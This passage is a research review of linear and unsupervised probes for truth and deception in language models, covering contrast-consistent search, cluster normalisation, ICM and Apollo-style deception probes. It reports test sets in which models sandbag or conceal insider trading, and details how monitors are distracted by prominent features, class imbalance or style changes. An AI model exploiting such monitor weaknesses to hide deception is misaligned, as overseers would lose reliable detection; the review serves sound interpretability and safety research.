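A better test would vary sentiment and truth independently. *Value Entanglement* (2026) used this approach for moral, grammatical and economic value, with 68 sentences that varied moral and grammatical quality independently and another 68 that did the same for moral and economic value. It reports that some language models conflate these kinds of value. Film reviews, which researchers have used to train unsupervised probes, don't provide such a test because the review's sentiment determines the correct answer.

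### Correct answers and answers the model endorses

A model usually judges true statements to be true, so a truth probe might track the model's verdict instead of the facts. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two for answers that models had written themselves. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each question eight times, and Lu kept one correct and one incorrect answer from each set of eight. The model then judged whether each answer was correct. Lu kept only the questions for which the model assigned a probability of at least 0.7 to either "yes" or "no" in both judgements. The activations came from the end of the answer, before the model had seen the request for a judgement.

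The conflict cases were correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu first built a probe from the difference between the average activations for correct, endorsed answers and for wrong, rejected ones. Correctness and the model's judgement always agree in these two groups, so on conflict cases the probe tracks whichever shifts the activations more. After the early layers, the model's judgement usually shifted them more, and the probes scored wrong but endorsed answers higher than correct but rejected ones. Lu also trained probes on correctness labels alone, using all the answers. In all eight transfers between mathematics and questions about films, these probes tracked the model's judgement on the conflict cases.

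Lu then estimated separate directions for correctness and judgement from the four combinations of the two. The judgement direction transferred between mathematics and films with an AUROC above 0.5 in every model. The correctness direction had an AUROC below 0.5 in every transfer. The difference remained after controlling for the likelihood and length of the answers, and it also appeared on two multiple-choice benchmarks.

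Lu estimated this direction specifically for correctness, but its AUROC could still fall below 0.5 if correctness has no common direction in the two subjects. A small overlap with the judgement direction would then be enough to reverse the ranking, because every conflict case pairs correctness with the opposite judgement.

The conflict cases are unusual because they come from questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and from judgements that it makes confidently but incorrectly. The results therefore don't show how often a probe would go wrong in ordinary use. The four models are also small by current standards. The results still matter for how truth probes are used. A probe that follows the model's judgement can help show what the model treats as correct, but it will miss errors that the model treats as correct. The subtitle of *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't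 Know?* (2025) states a related conclusion, that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge and not truthfulness.

### How widely truth directions transfer

Findings on whether truth probes transfer have varied with the datasets. An early forum report, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, found that 36% of methods kept more than 80% of the accuracy that direct training on the new dataset would give, which was its threshold for success. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that directions for whether a model's answers were correct did not transfer from one task to another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reconciles such findings by proposing that models have both general truth directions and directions specific to one domain. If so, how widely a probe generalises depends on which of them its training data favour. It can also change with the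 model, since post-training increased the separation between sycophantic lying and other kinds of falsehood.

How well probes detect truth also depends on how much computation is needed to check a statement. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became decodable in early to middle layers for simple facts, but much later for arithmetic and for statements that required counting cities in a list. Probes were reliable mainly where the model only had to recall facts, and their performance fell when it had to compute and store intermediate results. Telling the model to assess the statement's correctness changed the probes' directions and could improve transfer between factual tasks. The model's knowledge also matters. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared a full linear probe with a single truth axis in 14 models, and the more of the facts a model could not produce, the further the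 axis fell behind the probe.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) showed that placing a premise before a statement can also change a probe's score for it. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, tried to measure how context changes the truth direction. They gave four models a statement and instructed them to support or refute it, with and without relevant background text. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before the false response from the activation before the true one. The vectors with context were almost perpendicular to those without it in early layers, and the two became more similar in the middle layers. Context that contradicted the model's knowledge rotated the vectors more than context that agreed with it, and context generally made them longer.

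If these vectors represent truth, the rotation would weaken a probe trained without context. At an angle of 60 degrees, for example, only half of the new vector's length would lie along the old direction. But the measurement doesn't depend on which response is true, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement reverses both of its vectors and leaves their lengths and the angle between them unchanged. The angles therefore describe how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement. Adarsh and colleagues found that pushing activations along the vectors reliably reversed the models' outputs, but one would expect the same from a direction for supporting or refuting.

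Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer formats. Changing the statement itself can also worsen probes' performance. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) compared probes' performance on original and altered statements, and concluded that models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance to familiar text.

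## Unsupervised searches for knowledge and the features they find

To train a truth probe, a developer needs statements that people have labelled true or false. People can't label statements they know nothing about, and the probe learns any mistakes they make. Even correct labels reflect human knowledge, which may differ from the model's. In 2022, researchers proposed a way to find a model's knowledge in its activations without any labels. The method did well on standard benchmarks, but later work showed that it finds whatever feature most strongly separates the two copies of a contrast pair, which may not be truth.

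### Contrast-consistent search

A statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) expected few features other than truth to follow these rules in a language model. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in activation space that follows them.

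CCS turns yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", into contrast pairs. One copy of the question, x⁺, ends with the answer "Yes" and the other, x⁻, ends with "No", so exactly one is true. The researcher runs both copies through the network and stores the activations at the last token.

The two activations differ most obviously because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". CCS removes this difference through normalisation, which subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. If this works, the main difference left within each pair is that one text is true and the other false.

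A linear probe then gives each copy a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the copy is true. The loss for one question is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first (consistency) term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5. The second (confidence) term is small only if at least one probability is close to zero, so it penalises that solution. Training minimises the average loss over all questions. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and classifies the answer as "yes" if the average is above 0.5.

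The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that gets every answer wrong can be as consistent and confident as one that gets every answer right. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the test labels and reported the better one. They also suggested that conjunctions could identify the "true" end without labels, presumably because "A and B" is true less often than A alone.

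CCS was tested on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, logical inference, story endings and general questions. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% over five models. Asking the models directly, with a threshold set to split the answers evenly between the two options, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. Nearly two thirds of the gain over direct questioning came from one model, T5, where accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5%. On RoBERTa, CCS did slightly worse than direct questioning. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for direct questioning.

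The most direct test of the method's purpose used misleading prompts, which began with several questions answered incorrectly. Most models' answers hardly changed, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe could recover correct answers that the model no longer gave.

Two of the ten datasets consist of film and product reviews, where a probe for the correct answer can't be told apart from a probe for sentiment.

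### Any yes-or-no feature satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Let f be any feature that is either 1 or 0 for each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Consider a probe with these outputs:

p(x⁺) = f and p(x⁻) = 1 − f

Substituting them into the loss gives

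- consistency: [f − (1 − (1 − f))]² = [f − f]² = 0
- confidence: min{f, 1 − f}² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0

The total loss is zero, the lowest possible value. The probe's answer to the question is ½[f + 1 − (1 − f)] = f, so it answers "yes" whenever the number of letters is even. A training set of 600 questions can be answered in 2⁶⁰⁰ ways, and each of them gives zero loss. In supervised training, only the set of answers that matches the labels does.

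The second theorem covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1. For any probe and any yes-or-no classifier g, there is a new probe that has the same loss but gives g's answers. Wherever the original probe disagrees with g, the new probe replaces each of the two outputs p with 1 − p.

For this to work, flipping the outputs must leave the loss unchanged, and with the original loss it doesn't. Suppose the outputs are 0.9 and 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. After flipping, the outputs are 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is still 0.01, but the confidence term falls to 0.1² = 0.01, for a total of 0.02. The original confidence term rewards outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this asymmetry and replaced the term with

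min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²

In the example, the smallest of the four numbers is 0.1 both before and after flipping, so the total is 0.02 each time. They also used this version in their experiments.

Both theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can compute these functions or that training would find them. A linear probe can't compute every property of a text, although it can fit almost any set of answers to a small number of training texts. There are many solutions, and the one training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the optimiser. As with supervised probes, training is more likely to find a feature that moves the activations further, so CCS may still find truth if truth moves them far enough.

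### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distracting features to the prompts. They used the language models Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion), and a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions. They compared CCS with two standard unsupervised methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences between the two copies vary most, and k-means sorts the differences into two clusters. They trained each method 50 times with different random seeds.

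In the first experiment, a randomly chosen half of the film-review prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". The word was the same in both copies of a pair and was unrelated to the review. On Chinchilla, all three methods classified the original reviews well, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead. Many of the 50 CCS probes identified the word with 100% accuracy, while others did not.

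A probe trained on labels still classified the reviews well, so their sentiment remained decodable. The effect depended on the data and the model. On a topic-classification dataset, PCA and k-means still found the correct answer because it was more prominent than the added word. The instruction-tuned T5 was also more resistant, though some of its CCS probes still learned the word.

"Banana" appears in both copies of a pair, so a probe that simply detected it would give both copies the same score and have a high consistency loss. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how the method can still learn the added word, because a feature shared by both copies can produce a difference between them. Language models appear to represent combinations of features as well as individual features. One such combination is whether exactly one of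 two features is present. Let a be +1 if the text gives the answer "positive" and −1 if it gives "negative", and let d be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The product ad encodes such a combination.

| Answer and added word | a | d | ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive, Banana | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| negative, Banana | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| positive, Shed | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| negative, Shed | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The two copies of a pair have the same d but opposite values of ad. Now let r be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The product ar is +1 exactly when the text's answer is correct, so it represents truth. Suppose the activation is

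h = μ + a·v_a + d·v_d + r·v_r + ad·v_ad + ar·v_ar

where each v is the direction that encodes the feature in its subscript. If d and r are balanced and independent, normalisation removes μ and a·v_a. Subtracting the activation of the "negative" copy from that of the "positive" copy then leaves

2d·v_ad + 2r·v_ar

The direction for the word itself, v_d, has cancelled, but the word still determines the sign of the first term. If v_ad and v_ar are perpendicular, PCA sorts the prompts by Banana and Shed when v_ad is longer, and by the correct answer when v_ar is longer. Removing every such product would also remove truth, which is the product of the answer and the review.

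### Alice's opinions

In their second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the random words with a more natural distractor. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and stated her opinion, chosen at random, of whether the review was positive or negative. On Chinchilla, the methods CCS, PCA and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The instruction-tuned T5 showed a similar pattern only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

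Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may detect only whether two words match, rather than the model's representation of what Alice believes. If Alice thinks the review is "positive", the copy that also ends in "positive" repeats the word and the other copy does not. In the algebra above, with d standing for Alice's opinion, this match is the product ad. A probe that detects repeated words would therefore predict Alice's opinion perfectly, even if the model did not represent beliefs.

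The third experiment avoided repeated words by only implying the opinion. The task was to choose the topic of a text from two options. The prompt began with three worked examples in which Alice always answered incorrectly when the text was about a company and correctly otherwise. The prompt explained that she got companies wrong because she was an anti-capitalist. Half the test texts were about companies.

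On Chinchilla, almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers for companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic. Probes on the instruction-tuned T5 were accurate on both kinds of text, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on any of three other models. The prompt is also ambiguous, because its final line states what Alice says and the wrong topic completes it accurately. A probe that gives Alice's answer could therefore be tracking whether the text as written is true.

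### Three ways to ask the same question

In their fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added no distractor and compared three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default prompt gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true. The "literal" prompt added instructions to take questions literally and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had received these instructions.

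On Chinchilla, the default prompt gave the lowest accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. The other two models showed less consistent differences. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method for detecting knowledge should not depend on such details, and that a user without labels has no principled way to choose the prompt.

The instructions may instead make the model work out the answer more carefully, so that its activations contain more information about the truth, but Laurito and colleagues' results count against this. They ran a similar test with Mistral-7B, an open model, on a different set of true and false claims. PCA was 66% accurate with the default prompt and 79% with each of the other two, while CCS rose from 66% to 73% and 76%. A probe trained on labels was 81% accurate with all three prompts, so the prompt evidently changed how prominent truth was in the activations without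 changing how well a linear probe could decode it.

### What does the work in CCS

Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed on more questions than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Two independent classifiers that are each 80% accurate, for example, agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. Agreement above this level is weak evidence by itself, because any two classifiers may make mistakes on the same difficult questions.

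Burns and colleagues' original results give better evidence. Farquhar and colleagues, crediting Scott Emmons, note that PCA on the contrast pairs reached about 97–98% of the accuracy of CCS. The CCS loss therefore adds little once a researcher has built and normalised the pairs.

Farquhar and colleagues say that PCA ignores consistency entirely, but this isn't quite right. Let X and Y be the positions of the two copies along some direction. After normalisation, both average zero, so

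Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

Here E denotes the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the two copies lie on opposite sides of zero, which corresponds to consistency. Laurito and colleagues use this identity to explain why CCS favours prominent features. It also explains why PCA does nearly as well as CCS, since maximising the variance of the differences rewards both confidence and consistency.

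Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote CCS as an eigenvalue problem, the type of problem that PCA solves. Their version performs about as well as CCS and has an exact solution, so it does not depend on a random starting point. This version can't remove the ambiguity in the theorems, since a consistent direction may still represent something other than truth.

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, examined CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate. A single CCS probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate probes trained on each one. This suggests that CCS finds a feature the datasets share rather than a different shortcut in each.

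Other results were less favourable. Probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because the reported score was for the better of the two readings, which guarantees at least 50%. One of the method's developers replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets.

Roger then repeatedly retrained CCS, each time forcing the new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds, accuracy had fallen only slightly. Roger concluded that many directions look like truth and that it might be hard to identify the one that represents the model's beliefs. The CCS author disagreed, because perpendicular directions can carry the same information. Suppose all true statements sit at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate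 then separates them perfectly, so probes along the perpendicular axes all give identical answers. In support of this view, removing one direction, the difference between the average true and false activations, reduced both CCS and supervised probes to chance. To find out whether the 20 probes track different features, a researcher would have to compare their answers on conflict cases.

Roger's results also raise doubts about whether CCS outputs are probabilities. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every text has a loss of (0.4 − 0.6)² + 0.4² = 0.2. On new questions, trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this because they confidently gave both copies of a pair similar scores. Their answers could still be accurate, since the answer depends only on which copy scores higher. On GPT-J's last layer, adding a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer greatly reduced CCS's accuracy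 but not a supervised probe's. Reading the activations eight layers earlier made CCS less sensitive to such additions.

### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues' explanation of the Banana experiment suggests subtracting separate averages for the Banana and Shed texts. The standard normalisation subtracts a single average over all texts with the same answer, which fails to remove ad·v_ad because this term averages zero over those texts. Its average is not zero over only the Banana texts or only the Shed texts with that answer, so subtracting separate averages would remove it.

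Users of the method would not know which distractors their data contain, so Laurito and colleagues find the groups automatically. They average the activations of the two copies of each pair, which gives

μ + d·v_d + r·v_r

Every term that contains a, including the truth term, cancels in each pair's average. A clustering algorithm then groups the pairs by these averages. If it separates Banana from Shed, normalising within each cluster removes ad·v_ad, and the difference between the copies is just 2r·v_ar, the term that gives the correct answer.

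The table shows mean accuracy on film reviews for Mistral-7B.

| Distractor | Method | Standard normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% |
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |

Supervised probes reached 94% with random words and 85% with Alice's opinion. Cluster normalisation thus closed much of the gap in three of the four cases. It also helped on five other models when the distractors were random words. It made almost no difference in the three-prompt test, which had no distractor to remove.

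These experiments also found weaker distraction than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. With the standard normalisation, most CCS probes on Mistral-7B were close to chance at classifying the reviews, but only a few tracked Alice's opinion. On other models her opinion often did distract the probes, though still less than in the original experiments.

Because the averaged activations contain r·v_r, the sentiment of the review, the algorithm could group the pairs by sentiment instead of by the added word. All pairs in a cluster would then have the same correct answer, and normalisation would remove ar·v_ar, the truth feature. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the averages contain no information about the correct answer. This assumption seems to have held well enough in their experiments, but users without labels would find it hard to check.

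### Knowledge and simulated knowledge

Farquhar and colleagues expect that future methods will also struggle to distinguish a model's own knowledge from the beliefs of characters it represents. Language models predict text by many people, so they benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures or famous people believe. A character's beliefs can be just as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Adding more logical rules might exclude the "Banana" feature, but not the beliefs of a character who reasons well from false premises. Levinstein and Herrmann had argued in the same year that consistency alone can't identify truth. Laurito and colleagues state that cluster normalisation does not solve this problem.

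Testing whether a probe tracks the model's knowledge or a character's answer requires questions for which both are known. Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, did this by fine-tuning models to make systematic errors whenever the prompt mentioned a character called Bob. Because the errors follow a rule, the researchers know what Bob would answer and can test probes on the questions he gets wrong. On these questions, many of the linear probes reported the correct answer even though the model gave Bob's. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites this work as evidence that probes can recover correct answers when a model's output is wrong.

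This result is somewhat encouraging because a model that gives a character's answer may still represent the correct one, and a probe can find it. However, the researchers had trained the errors into the models, and a model that learns a false belief during ordinary training might not represent the truth separately. The result also provides little evidence about searches without labels, since a supervised probe can use labels to find a feature that isn't the most prominent.

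### Searching for labels instead of directions

Later work on unsupervised elicitation, the attempt to get a model's best answers without human labels, has moved away from probes. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which looks for a good set of labels instead of a direction in activation space. Given many claims, it labels each one true or false so as to maximise

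U = αP − I

P measures how well the labels predict one another. For each claim, the pretrained model is given the other claims with their labels and assigns a probability to this claim's label. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled true. The constant α sets the balance between P and I.

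The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps any change that raises U and occasionally one that lowers U, which helps it escape poor solutions. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels.

The table compares the accuracy of ICM with that of CCS and of fine-tuning on human-provided labels. The three tasks are judging solutions to maths problems (GSM8K), judging answers to TruthfulQA questions, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca).

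| Task | CCS | ICM | Human-provided labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

For GSM8K and TruthfulQA the human-provided labels are the benchmarks' correct answers, and for Alpaca they are the judgements of individual crowd workers. The CCS figures use the best layer and the better of the two readings, which favours CCS. But ICM fine-tunes the whole model while CCS trains only a linear probe, so part of the difference may come from fine-tuning.

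Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to label training data for an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the assistant performed as well as one trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

They present mutual predictability as their answer to Farquhar and colleagues. It excludes arbitrary labellings, because a model can't predict labels that follow no pattern it recognises. ICM also settles which answers are the true ones by relying on the ordinary meaning of "true" in the prompt. Logical consistency again seems to contribute less. Removing it made TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, although on Alpaca the search then almost always gave every comparison the same label.

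However, mutual predictability doesn't exclude every distractor. If each prompt states Alice's opinion, labels that copy Alice are easy to predict from one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of such methods in which the most coherent set of answers is the one with the shortest description when the pretrained model is used as the code. Coherence therefore favours answers to which the model already assigns high probability. These will often be true, but they could also be common misconceptions or the opinions of a character in the prompt.

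Wen and colleagues demonstrated one limit of ICM using pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. This shows that ICM can't find a preference unless the prompt or the model's training suggests it. The experiment doesn't test what happens when the prompt names the right concept but another feature is more prominent.

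### When truth is not the most prominent feature

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, comparing CCS, PCA and several other methods on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The other methods included bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels examples, then labels again with its own earlier labels in the prompt. This produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less computation. Another method was a supervised probe trained on easy comparisons between numbers, in the hope that it would also work on harder tasks.

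The experiment used correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems and added one of three distractors to a solution chosen at random. When the prompt said that a character agreed with the solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. The character's agreement is similar to Alice's opinion in the 2023 work by Farquhar and colleagues, so their main finding also applies to a newer model and a harder task. But the drop was much less severe than the complete failure they saw on Chinchilla.

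Distractors that occur naturally in the data had a stronger effect. The LIAR dataset contains political statements labelled for accuracy and for political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, every method except ensembles of many principal components gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. On a dataset of online comments, the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, but the answers of every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. No method avoided the distractor on both datasets. The supervised probe trained on number comparisons failed on both, so using labels from an easier task was not enough.

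Truth can also become less prominent if most of the training examples have the same answer. In the algebra above, the truth feature contributes 2r·v_ar to the differences between copies. If a share s of the claims is true, the variance of r is 4s(1 − s), which is 1 when half the claims are true but only 0.04 when 99% are. In the 99% case, a balanced distractor is as prominent as truth even if its direction is only one fifth as long. If all the claims are true, normalisation removes the truth feature completely.

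Results on the maths problems only partly confirmed this. CCS and PCA did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, as the algebra predicts. But they did at least as well as usual when all the solutions were incorrect, which Canavan and colleagues found surprising. The simple model of the activations must therefore be incomplete.

Imbalance matters in practice because monitors look for rare events. Canavan and colleagues also tried to separate malicious from harmless sequences of computer commands. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, no method that used those examples had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons instead reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model. Canavan and colleagues add in an accompanying post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), that performance was already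 low on balanced data, partly because of prominent features such as answer length.

These tests are the best evidence on how far the 2023 result still holds. The theorems concern the CCS loss itself, so later models cannot change them. The experimental claim, that unsupervised methods find the most prominent feature, has held up for CCS and PCA, but how much harm this does varies with the model, the prompt and the distractor. On many benchmarks, truth is prominent enough for the methods to work. ICM is a clear improvement on those benchmarks, but its resistance to distractors is less certain because Canavan and colleagues tested only a related method that needs less compute. The Llama models they tested are also far weaker than the best current models, which may represent truth more prominently but may also represent other people's beliefs in more detail.

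A user without labels can't tell which situation applies. Canavan and colleagues even used test labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's direction meant "true". If people can't judge the answers, as when an AI breaks the law in ways nobody would notice, they can't tell when a probe has found political leaning or answer length instead of truth. Canavan and colleagues therefore recommend testing new methods on labelled datasets that contain the distractors and imbalances expected in use.

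## Probes for deception and the instructions used to train them

A deception probe should detect when a model says something it believes to be false, but researchers have no reliable record of a model's beliefs to use as labels. Instead, they usually instruct the model to be honest or deceptive and use the instruction as the label. These probes have detected several kinds of deception that were absent from their training data. They also flag some honest text as deceptive, and their performance depends heavily on the instructions used in training.

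### One true statement, two instructions

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published an influential version of the method in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe it in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The Apollo researchers take a true statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and insert it as the model's reply in two copies of a conversation. In one, the instruction before the reply is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world". In the other, "a deceptive person" replaces "an honest person". The researchers discard the last five tokens of the reply and train a logistic regression on the activations of the remaining tokens to predict which instruction came before the reply.

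The ending has to be cut because it would show that the statement is true. After "The blue whale is the", the model could still continue with the truth or a lie. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) rebuilt the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 306 facts. In one of their examples, the probe reads only seven of the conversation's 56 tokens, those in "The planet Pluto was reclassified as" plus an end marker.

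Both copies contain the same reply, so its topic, vocabulary and truth can't predict the label. This rules out several shortcuts described in earlier sections, but the instruction can still predict the label. Activations at each token carry information from earlier tokens, so a probe that reads only the reply can still detect that the prompt contained the word "deceptive". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues interpreted the difference in activations between the two copies as the model's intent to complete the fact deceptively, but it could also reflect the assigned persona or the mere mention of deception.

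Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with three main kinds of deception: concealing insider trading, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and playing characters with a reason to lie. *Cross-Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, a forum post from August 2026, recalculated all nine of their published AUROCs, which range from 0.96 to 0.999. Bajwa and Poesio give the role-play figure as 0.964. But the probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies. In a passage that Jayabahu quotes, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that its score depends on whether the scenario relates to deception as well as on whether the reply is deceptive.

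Bajwa and Poesio's results on the smaller model fit this description. In the AI Liar test set they used, the honest and deceptive versions have the same question and answer and differ only in the background information in the system prompt. Four of their five probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on this set. In their role-play data, each scenario comes with one honest and one deceptive reply. A probe that responded only to the scenario would give both replies the same score and have an AUROC of 0.5. The best probe reached 0.706, so it detected something about the replies, but much less than the AI Liar results would suggest.

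Bajwa and Poesio attribute the gap between 0.706 and Apollo's 0.964 to model size. The test data may also contribute. The role-play data that Apollo released contain 84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues rather than matched pairs, so the scenario can help predict the label.

### Alarms on fiction, code and correct answers

*Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?* (Levy, 2024) had already examined false alarms in an earlier detector of this type. Levy trained the detector on Mistral-7B's activations, using contrasting prompts designed to elicit honesty and dishonesty, and then tested it on several kinds of everyday request. It distinguished facts from requested lies well, and also flagged made-up answers to unanswerable questions, such as one about the ingredients of a "Grinmoss Potion".

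The detector also fired when the model wrote fiction and when it correctly solved coding and simple reasoning problems. Small changes to a request could set it off. A function that printed "hello world" ten times triggered it much less than one that printed "do as i say". It reacted to a subtraction problem about invented "qubiots" but not to the same problem about dollars. It also tended to fire on negations. When Levy inserted the answer to "Do you like dogs?", the detector fired on "No" and not on "Yes".

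Levy suggested that the detector responds whenever the model does something other than recall facts. The training data could not rule this out, because every honest example was also a recalled fact. Levy then added training pairs of fiction and lies, with the fiction labeled honest. With these pairs, a logistic regression stopped flagging fiction but still flagged reasoning problems. Detectors based on principal components or differences in means did not improve. The tests used only 20 requests for fiction and 20 for factual writing, and the pattern of errors varied between language models.

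Natarajan and colleagues report that Parrack and colleagues (2025) found that the instruction-pair method itself produces similar false alarms on fiction and role-play. In their own example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The default probe flagged the model's truthful reply as deceptive, while a probe trained with instructions about outright lies did not.

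Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. It may instead have reacted to the instruction to omit information, which is present whether or not the reply is honest. One example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the probe would be a poor monitor for a company's customer-service model if either were true.

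### Changes of style and dataset

Instruction-pair training data are also uniform in style. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes' AUROCs were at least 0.998 on unaltered test data but fell sharply under eight changes of style. According to Jayabahu's summary, the probes on the largest model fell to about chance.

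Changing the threshold would not solve this problem, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The style must have affected the two classes differently or obscured the difference between them with other variation.

Adding examples in several styles to the training data raised the mean AUROC on styles absent from training to between 0.979 and 0.983 for both the 4-billion and the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar concludes that the narrow training data caused both the collapse and the larger model's apparent weakness. The activations contained a signal that survives a change of style, but the improvement does not show whether that signal is deception or the presence of an instruction to deceive.

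Kumar did rule out one alternative explanation, that the probes measured the model's uncertainty about its next word. Regressing out this uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. This result is more informative than the earlier regression on reasoning types, because uncertainty was only moderately correlated with the probes' scores and did not duplicate the label.

Probes also fail when the kind of deception changes. *Cross-Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* used Apollo's role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging data to train ordinary supervised probes on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On held-out examples from the same dataset, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across the 30 tests where the training and test datasets differed, the mean was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273, so they usually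 scored deceptive replies lower than honest ones.

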